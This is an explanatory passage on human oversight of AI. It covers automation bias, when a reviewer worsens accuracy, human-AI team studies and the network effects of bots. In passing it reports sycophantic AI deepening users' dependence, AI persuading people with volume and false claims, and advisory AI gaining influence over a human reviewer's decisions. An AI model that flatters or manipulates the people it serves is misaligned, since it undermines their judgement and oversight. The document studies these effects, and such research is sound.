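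With the explanations, 46 more answers are right, but people stop only a third of the machine's errors instead of half. Their sensitivity, in signal detection terms, is about 0.84 in both columns, so they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, only more willing to approve. That willingness helps while the machine is mostly right, but it does harm in the cases where a human check matters.

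A language model can produce a fluent reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and a reader who cannot check the reason has to judge it by how convincing it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

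Some explanations do help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on the incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself, which a reader can spot without knowing the subject.

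Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had reached a compatible result in 2023 with mazes, where explanations reduced overreliance if they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze unaided. A highlighted route through a hard maze does this, since anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Few business or medical decisions can be explained in a way that is so easy to check.

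The other approach is to change what the person has to do. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These measures reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and a company that wants a popular product will be tempted to drop them. Budzyń and colleagues mention the same kind of measure as a possible protection for doctors' skills.

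Effort seems to matter for learning as well. In a randomised experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the library less well afterwards and were not significantly faster on average. Within that group, developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who only had it write code. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious.

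Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies. Independent experts would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without help from an AI. For each important aspect of the research, at least one of those people would have to understand it. If nobody understood an aspect, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the research until someone could explain it.

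The audits need only a small sample. If the responsible people could not explain a quarter of the projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If they could not explain 5%, the same chance would take 90 audits. The audits would still not show that the people who understand a project can change it. Bodkin and colleagues also don't require anyone to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field knows, so a company could pass every audit while its models did things that nobody could explain.

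### Steering without understanding

Requiring people to understand what they approve may set the standard too high. People have long steered things they did not understand. The Sumerian scribe kept his grain accounts without a theory of the economy, a voter can help remove a government without following monetary policy, and a shareholder can help vote out directors without knowing how the factory works. The definition of real influence also does not include understanding.

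The scribe is the weakest example, because he had no say in what the accounts were for, and the voter is a better one. Someone who has lost a job and sees food prices rising can vote against the government without knowing which policy was at fault. This works if voters can see the results that matter to them and can vote the government out. It also helps if those results depend at least partly on what the government did. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels have argued that a series of shark attacks in 1916 lost President Wilson votes in New Jersey's beach towns. Others dispute the finding, but if it is right, those voters had real influence and used it for a reason unrelated to the president's conduct.

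Shareholders usually depend on someone else to tell them the results. Enron, an American energy company, reported healthy profits for years before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its shareholders could sell their shares or vote at meetings, but many did neither in time because the accounts were misleading. Shareholders can do without understanding a business only because auditors are supposed to understand it for them, and Enron's auditors failed. So the reply still depends on somebody understanding the business, even if the shareholders don't.

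The same weakness affects people who direct AI agents by their results. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, describes an advanced stage of AI adoption in which "you steer by intent and monitor by exception" (quoted by Bodkin and colleagues). People state what they want and look only at the cases that stand out. This could work well if something independent of the agents flags those cases. If the agents write the tests, run them and report the results, the person, like an Enron shareholder, has to judge the work from reports by those who did it.

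Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows what an agent has done without relying on the agent's account. It lists the files the agent has altered, deleted or renamed, and holds back the changes until the user accepts or discards them. Instead of deciphering a command, the user only has to recognise that, say, a folder of family photographs should not be on the list. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents that could see this information noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the job and left it to the user to reject them.

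This works for files because the damage is visible at once and the system can reverse it. The system cannot undo an agent's reading of a password, so it has to block that access beforehand. Other outcomes take years to appear. A missed adenoma causes no symptoms on the day, and neither the doctor nor the patient knows it is there. The Polish centres could detect the fall in adenoma detection only because somebody had counted the adenomas found across hundreds of patients.

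People also need a means of control that can change the outcome. A voter has little influence over a policy that every party supports, and a shareholder with a few shares has almost none over any of the company's decisions. Dismissing a government or switching off a system takes much less understanding than correcting one of its decisions, but it also ends whatever was going well, so people will tolerate a lot before they do it.

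Turning off an AI system is a real option only if something can replace it. A hospital whose detection software began to miss cancers could see this in its figures and turn the software off, even if no one there understood how it worked. Its patients would then depend on how well the doctors could still find adenomas by themselves.

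## Checking independence: automation bias and human-machine teams

A second opinion is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose software misreads 10% of a clinic's X-rays, and a doctor working alone would too. If their mistakes are unrelated, both misread the same X-ray only 1% of the time, so most errors show up as disagreements. If the doctor looks at the software's answer first and always adopts it, both are wrong about the same 10% and they never disagree.

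A doctor who checks a machine's X-ray readings may have enough time, see every X-ray and know how to read it, and still add nothing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, removes the independence that makes a second opinion useful. Psychologists have measured this bias since the 1990s.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known early experiment, which compared people who had a computer to help them monitor a simulated flight with people who did not. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each made eight short flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and also had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half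 had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who relied on it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without an aid missed 0.18. Failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it is an *error of omission*. In another six events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Following wrong advice despite better evidence is an *error of commission*. Only one student with the aid avoided this error entirely, and 23% made it all six times.

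Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the result as a warning about modern cockpits. But Skitka's totals show that the students also benefited from the aid.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
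| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students did better overall with the aid, so someone who wanted the most correct responses would keep it. But anyone counting on the students to catch the aid's mistakes would have lost about half of that protection.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when it was right about 94% of the time. So people who doubt a machine in general may still fail to check it in a particular case. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both errors through attention. People with several things to do look less often at whatever the machine seems to be handling, and they may look at an instrument without taking in what it shows. They concluded that this happens to experts as well as novices and to teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions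 do not reliably prevent it. However, the attention that Skitka's students saved did not measurably improve their steering, so the experiment doesn't show where that attention went.

Warnings may help with a related problem, in which people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples, first with an AI that misclassified one kind of sample and then without it. Warning them about possible errors made them adopt less of the AI's bias.

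### Rejecting good advice

People can also be too reluctant to follow a machine, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. It leads them to reject correct advice. An organisation that measures only how often its staff follow bad advice could mistake a general reluctance to follow advice for good judgement.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tried to measure both errors in the same task. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a guide.

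Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing. The public responded about equally to both descriptions.

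The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably too high. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easy rounds should have included advice. The analysis counts 1,592, which is close to that total, so it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the correct advice and who had no reason to change it.

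The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is better supported, though its cause is uncertain because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people were not randomly assigned to military training. Even if training did help cadets resist bad advice, they might also ignore good advice.

### Mammograms and exam papers

Professional experience only partly protects against automation bias. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

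| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The falls in accuracy are very large, but correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column, so the table doesn't show how far wrong suggestions lowered accuracy below what the radiologists could have managed alone. The radiologists were also tested with a machine that was wrong 30% of the time just after it had been perfect. The experiment used no real AI, so progress in the technology doesn't make the result out of date, but radiologists who now work with AI every day may have learned to be more careful.

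Experience helped more in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

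According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an AI assistant for pathologists improved their performance overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. This is much the same trade-off as in the flight simulator.

All these readers had to interpret a difficult image, so some may have deferred because they were unsure. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, removed most of that difficulty. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. They randomly told each teacher either that a colleague had given the mark or that an AI had. The mark was harsh for teachers whose exercise had four correct answers and deserved 8, and lenient for those whose exercise had one correct answer and deserved 2. The teachers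 then gave their own mark.

The experiment measured how far the teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient mark | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh marks, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.30 points after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, region and subject (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The study's headline figure of 22% comes from this estimate. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

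Teachers stopped well short of the fair mark even when they thought a colleague had given the 5. Most of the problem was a reluctance to move far from any existing mark, and the AI label made it somewhat worse. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents the finding as a flaw in human oversight of AI, which is accurate but incomplete. An organisation that replaced the AI with a human first marker would still have a weak check.

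Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the teachers' belief that a harsh AI was competent. This explanation is shaky because teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both situations, and gave those ratings after choosing a mark. The label's effect was clearest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but the results don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology make better overseers.

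### Patriot and Aegis

An organisation's training and default settings can make either kind of error more likely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can guide a missile to intercept them. Both can leave identification and firing to people, or identify targets and fire automatically while a person watches and can stop an engagement.

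The Army's 2002 guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement the default, because operators have very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed a target that the system had misidentified.

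The operators who confirmed those targets were in the loop and could have stopped the missile by refusing. They had a great deal of influence according to the formula, but they had learned to trust the system and react quickly, so in practice its classification determined whether they fired. In a later review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed the displays, the software and the operating rules, so automation bias was only part of the cause.

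The Navy relied more on people. Several sailors take part in identifying a radar contact and can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported it as military and descending.

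This contrast rests on a handful of accidents in different wars, which can't show which policy is safer. Some of the evidence for the Navy's attitude also dates from after the shootdown. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, but it also told them to assume a contact was an enemy if it gave no correct response and time was short. So distrusting the machine did not necessarily make a crew slower to fire.

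Both crews had to decide quickly, but automation bias doesn't require time pressure. Kahn and colleagues also cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The people in charge had years to reconsider, but they found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the computer was wrong.

### Whether people and AI do better together

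If people and machines make different mistakes, a team of both should be able to outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combines 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed.

They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the scores.

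| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
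| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The teams usually beat people working alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person to a stronger AI therefore tends to lower performance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Two of the underlying experiments show why it matters whether the people or the AI are better at the task. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. A person who cannot recognise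 a fake review has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

The average combines results that varied enormously between experiments. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores also makes the standard slightly harder to beat, because luck helps decide which party comes out ahead, whereas an organisation would have to know in advance which one to use. The gain in creative tasks was not significantly different from zero, although it did differ significantly from the loss in decisions. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro says many organisations may be overestimating how well their current systems work and need to measure them.

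AI has also changed a lot since June 2023, so the overall average is a poor guide to today's teams. The losses where the AI was stronger may matter more now, because AI is stronger at more tasks. Newer results don't suggest that the problem has gone away. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had teams check whether other researchers could reproduce published findings in social science. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams in which AI led the work, but no better than teams without AI.

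The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first released in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. A typical study gave participants about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

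Teams that received feedback scored slightly above the better of people or AI alone (g = 0.12), and teams without feedback scored below it (g = −0.17), but neither estimate clearly differed from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers. Teams with both explanations and feedback scored above the baseline (g = 0.30), though this estimate didn't clearly differ from zero either, while teams with explanations but no feedback scored clearly below it (g = −0.31). Feedback may help because it lets people learn which explanations to believe.

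None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Feedback is also easier to provide in a laboratory than at work. An experimenter who asks people to identify birds knows the right answers, but a doctor may not learn for years that a scan showed an early cancer. Testers could supply some of the missing feedback by planting errors and immediately telling reviewers which ones they missed.

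Learning can also raise accuracy while reducing independence. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that participants who had useful information learned to align with an AI that was better than they were. That was sensible if they only wanted correct answers, but the more a person learns to agree with the machine, the less information their judgement adds. An organisation can keep both sets of information by collecting human and AI judgements separately and combining them statistically, as some hybrid groups of doctors and AI models do.

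### When a reviewer makes the results worse

Suppose an AI gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases. A reviewer catches and corrects 30% of those errors, but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct answers. In 1,000 cases:

- The AI makes 50 errors, and the reviewer corrects 15 of them, leaving 35.
- The AI gives 950 correct answers, and the reviewer turns 19 of them into errors.
- The final number of errors is 35 + 19 = 54.

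The error rate has risen from 5% to 5.4%, even though the reviewer is careful enough to be 15 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. Their override rate of 3.4% would not arouse suspicion. They also have real influence, because they decide the outcome of each case. The results get worse because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so overturning even a small share of the correct answers can add more errors than the reviewer fixes.

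The same calculation works for any reviewer. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The reviewer improves the results if this is lower than e, which happens when the corrected errors outnumber the new ones:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Dividing both sides by e × f gives the break-even condition:

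c / f > (1 − e) / e

For an AI with a 5% error rate, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of only 0.30 / 0.02 = 15. To break even, they would have to correct 38% of the errors or wrongly overturn no more than about 1.6% of the correct answers.

| AI's error rate | Ratio needed to break even | Share of errors a reviewer must correct if f is 2% |
|---|---|---|
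| 20% | 4 | 8% |
| 5% | 19 | 38% |
| 2% | 49 | 98% |
| 1% | 99 | More than 100%, which is impossible |

As an AI improves, the standard its reviewers must meet rises steeply. A reviewer who was useful when the AI was wrong in one case in five may become harmful when it is wrong in one in a hundred, even if the reviewer's work has not changed.

The same formula applies to the hotel and bird experiments. The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both, so people needed a ratio of only 73 / 27, or about 2.7. People judging hotel reviews fell short of that ratio, but people identifying birds raised accuracy from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors.

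A reviewer can sometimes pass the test without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The reviewer in the example has a sensitivity of about 1.5 by the signal detection formula. If they kept that sensitivity but demanded stronger evidence before overturning an answer, they might overturn only 0.5% of the correct answers and fix about 15% of the errors. They would then fix about 7 errors and create about 5, reducing the final error rate to 4.7%. Telling this reviewer to intervene more often would increase the error rate.

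Sending reviewers only the cases in which the AI is least certain can also help. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are uncertain and contain 30 of the 50 errors. The original reviewer, reviewing only these, would correct 9 errors and create 1 or 2, so the final error rate would fall to about 4.2%. This assumes that the reviewer does as well on uncertain cases as on others, though uncertain cases may be harder. The 20 errors that the AI made with confidence would also go unchecked.

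The break-even condition treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. In the example, the reviewer prevents 15 errors and causes 19. The reviewer would still be worth having if the prevented errors were, on average, more than about 1.3 times (19 / 15) as harmful as the new ones. A hospital might accept many unnecessary follow-up scans to avoid one missed cancer. But it should estimate how harmful each kind of error is before it looks at the reviewers' results, or it could choose weights that justify any reviewer.

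Whether a person influences decisions is therefore a separate question from whether they make them more accurate. The reviewer in the example has influence but raises the error rate. Someone who approved everything would have no influence and would leave the error rate at 5%, which is lower. An organisation that wants fewer errors may therefore have good reason to remove a person who affects the outcome, and keeping people in charge may mean accepting more errors.

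### When a person's values justify the role

The calculation assumes that each case has a right answer that doesn't depend on the reviewer. Whether a scan shows an aneurysm has such an answer. But whether the patient should have surgery depends partly on how they weigh a small risk of sudden death against the dangers of the operation, so two patients with identical scans can reasonably choose differently. Software that predicted the results of surgery perfectly would still need information about what each patient cared about, so the patient's role in the decision doesn't depend on forecasting better than the software.

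Vaccaro and colleagues note that an organisation may have to keep people involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or because the AI does not share human values. In those cases, the useful question is whether people do better with the AI than without it, even if the AI alone would score higher on a goal that someone had to choose.

Many decisions mix facts with values. When Goulas and colleagues invited comments, about three in four of the teachers who had reservations about AI marking raised moral concerns, such as its inability to allow for illness or a difficult home. One teacher asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. The teacher could count her correct answers as well as any software, but it was harder to decide whether a grade should record only what a pupil knew or also take account of what would happen to her.

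The experiment's measure could not identify a decision of this kind. A teacher who knew that an exercise deserved 2 but gave it 5 out of mercy would be 3 points from the fair mark, as would a teacher who gave it 5 without reading it. To tell them apart, a school would have to ask teachers to record the facts separately from the reasons for any exception.

Separating the two also prevents people from using values to excuse mistakes. A judge may have the authority to show mercy, but that doesn't make the judge better than a laboratory at matching fingerprints. If the law leaves the sentence to the judge's discretion and the fingerprint match to evidence, a machine could help with the match while the judge still decides the sentence.

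Values also do not justify a role for just anyone. The patient has a claim to decide about surgery because it is the patient's body. A judge has authority from the law and must usually give reasons that a higher court can examine. The admissions overseer who marks down applicants of colour is also acting on values, but has no right to impose them on the applicants. The case for a person's role is strongest when the choice depends on what people want or owe each other, and when that person must live with the result or answer to those who will.

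Someone with such a role can still lose it to automation bias. A patient may accept whichever treatment the software lists first, just as the teachers stayed close to the mark they were given. The catch rate can't measure this, since neither treatment is an error. A hospital could instead ask patients about their priorities before they see any recommendation, and randomly vary which treatment the software lists first. It could then compare how strongly the priorities and the order predict patients' choices.

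## Who influences whom in mixed groups of people and machines

A moderator's decisions train a classifier and so influence its scores next month, while its current scores influence what the moderator decides today. In a network of many people and machines, all of them can influence one another at once, so a study of one moderator may miss most of that influence. Experimenters can trace some of it by changing a few members of a group and observing how the others respond.

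### Three bots among seventeen people

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave groups of 20 players a colouring puzzle. The players were connected in a network where a few had many neighbours and most had few. Every player chose green, orange or purple and could change colour at any time. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour, but players could see only their own colour and their neighbours'. Each group had five minutes, and its pay depended on how long it took.

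In some groups, three simple programs, or bots, replaced three of the people. Like the people, the bots saw only their neighbours, and they normally picked whichever colour reduced conflicts with those neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule, while others chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis also varied whether they placed the bots in positions with many neighbours, in positions with few, or at random.

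Human-only groups solved 20 of 30 puzzles, with a median time of 232 seconds. Groups that included well-connected bots acting randomly 10% of the time solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103 seconds.

Randomness helped because players often got stuck. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Neither can switch without creating a new conflict, so both stay green and the group fails. A random change briefly makes things worse, but it can lead other players to change colours and reach a solution. Bots that never acted randomly made the people around them less random too, which kept them stuck for longer. Bots that acted randomly 30% of the time unsettled the whole group. When bots acted randomly 10% of the time, conflicts cleared faster, even between people who had no bot as a neighbour.

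So bots making up just 15% of a group changed how the people treated each other and more than halved the median time. In a further experiment, Shirado and Christakis told players about the bots and found much the same benefit. However, the original set-up was the only one of nine with bots that differed significantly from people alone (p = 0.015). If the bots made no difference, the chance of at least one result this strong in nine independent comparisons would be about 13%. An overall test found differences among the groups (p = 0.024), so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

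The bots' influence depended on their position in the network. Bots with few neighbours made little difference. Groups made up only of people did best when their best-connected players occasionally made a seemingly wrong choice. This fits Hibbard's view that large nodes matter most, but the bots had no aims that conflicted with the players'. The experimenters had chosen the bots' positions and behaviour to help the group, so by the definition of real influence, the experimenters were steering the group.

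Bots can also influence a group by changing who deals with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a game in which they could contribute to a common good. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game. Social media software has similar power when it selects whose posts people see.

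### What physicians add to language models

People can improve a group's results even when the machines in it are better on average. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written descriptions of patients from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 answers from physicians and gave the same descriptions to five language models. Physicians and models each ranked possible diagnoses without seeing the others' lists.

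Software then merged the lists. Each diagnosis received a score from every source that had listed it, equal to the source's weight divided by the diagnosis's position on that source's list. The weights depended on accuracy in earlier cases.

Suppose a model has a weight of 0.6 and a physician has 0.4. The model puts pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the physician lists only the clot. Pneumonia scores 0.6 and the clot scores 0.6/2 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the clot comes first even though the model has the greater weight. If the model hadn't listed it, the clot would have scored 0.4 and come second, where a treating doctor could still see it.

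Mixed groups of physicians and models did better than individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only one kind. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, yet adding a single physician to a model still helped, because the two made different mistakes. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those, which is at least about one case in ten overall. The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so a second model is a poor substitute for a person who thinks independently. A group of physicians also gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

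These models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and newer ones may miss fewer diagnoses. The platform's editors also chose cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues think the gains in ordinary clinics would probably be smaller. However, a physician in a clinic can examine the patient and ask a question that nobody has written down.

The design avoids the problem that Vaccaro and colleagues found in teams where a person decides after seeing the AI's answer. But it gives physicians no veto, and their influence depends on a weight they don't set. If the models improved and the software cut the physician's weight to 0.3, pneumonia would score higher than the clot, 0.70 to 0.65. The same answer from the physician would no longer change which diagnosis came first.

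### When the machine shapes the person's decision

Most people who use AI at work see its answers before they decide, and those answers may change how they judge later cases. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports this effect across a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. AI systems tended to amplify biases, and people who interacted with them became more biased themselves. Their bias grew more than it did when people interacted with other people, partly because of how participants perceived AI, and they were often unaware of the increase.

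Suppose half of a company's customer messages are angry, but its staff label 53% of them as angry. A model trained on these labels may exaggerate this bias and label 60% as angry. Staff who work with the model gradually start to label 56% as angry, and the company uses their new labels to train the next model. The staff still influence each new model, but their labels increasingly reflect the exaggeration of earlier models.

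An AI that flatters its users may make them less likely to notice its influence. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review of mental health risks, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that overly agreeable AI responses made people more trusting and dependent, and less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others.

AI systems can also influence people through deliberate persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who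 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters could choose the issues, research them and win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
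| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are relative to a chat about a non-political topic. Coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

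In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. But a decision, such as a reviewer's approval, often takes effect long before the persuasion fades.

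This weakens the claim that people steer because the formula for real influence starts from the person's decision and leaves out where it came from. Consider the loan officer whose influence was 0.90. Suppose that for a certain kind of application, the officer would approve 40% unaided but 70% after a conversation with an AI assistant. The assistant's influence on whether the bank pays out is

(0.70 − 0.40) × 0.90 = 0.27

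At the bank where the officer's influence was 0.03, the same conversation would give the assistant an influence of less than 0.01. The more a person's decision matters, the more someone can gain by persuading them. An organisation that gives a person the final decision may therefore give much of the influence over that decision to the AI that advises them, or to whoever instructs that AI.

Persuasion is not always a loss of control, since a doctor who changes a diagnosis after hearing a good argument is still using their judgement. But the doctor should also be able to resist a bad argument, and here the evidence is worrying. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. False claims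 could probably have persuaded them about as much as true ones.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policies, and an experienced doctor or engineer might be harder to persuade on a question in their own field. Researchers also assigned the positions that the AI systems argued for. So these experiments show how people could use AI to influence other people, but don't test what an AI with its own aims would do.

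### The people behind Moltbook's agents

Only AI agents were supposed to post on Moltbook, an online forum that opened in late January 2026, and it appeared to have no people in it. Within days, some agents had announced a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity, and Elon Musk had called the site "the very early stages of the singularity."

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out how much of this was prompted by people. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a regular cycle to read the site and decide whether to post. On Moltbook, the cycle lasted at least four hours. But a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore took regular gaps between posts as a sign that an agent was acting by itself, and irregular gaps as a sign of human prompting.

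The measure was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has a coefficient of about 0.2. One that posts after gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of 1.5.

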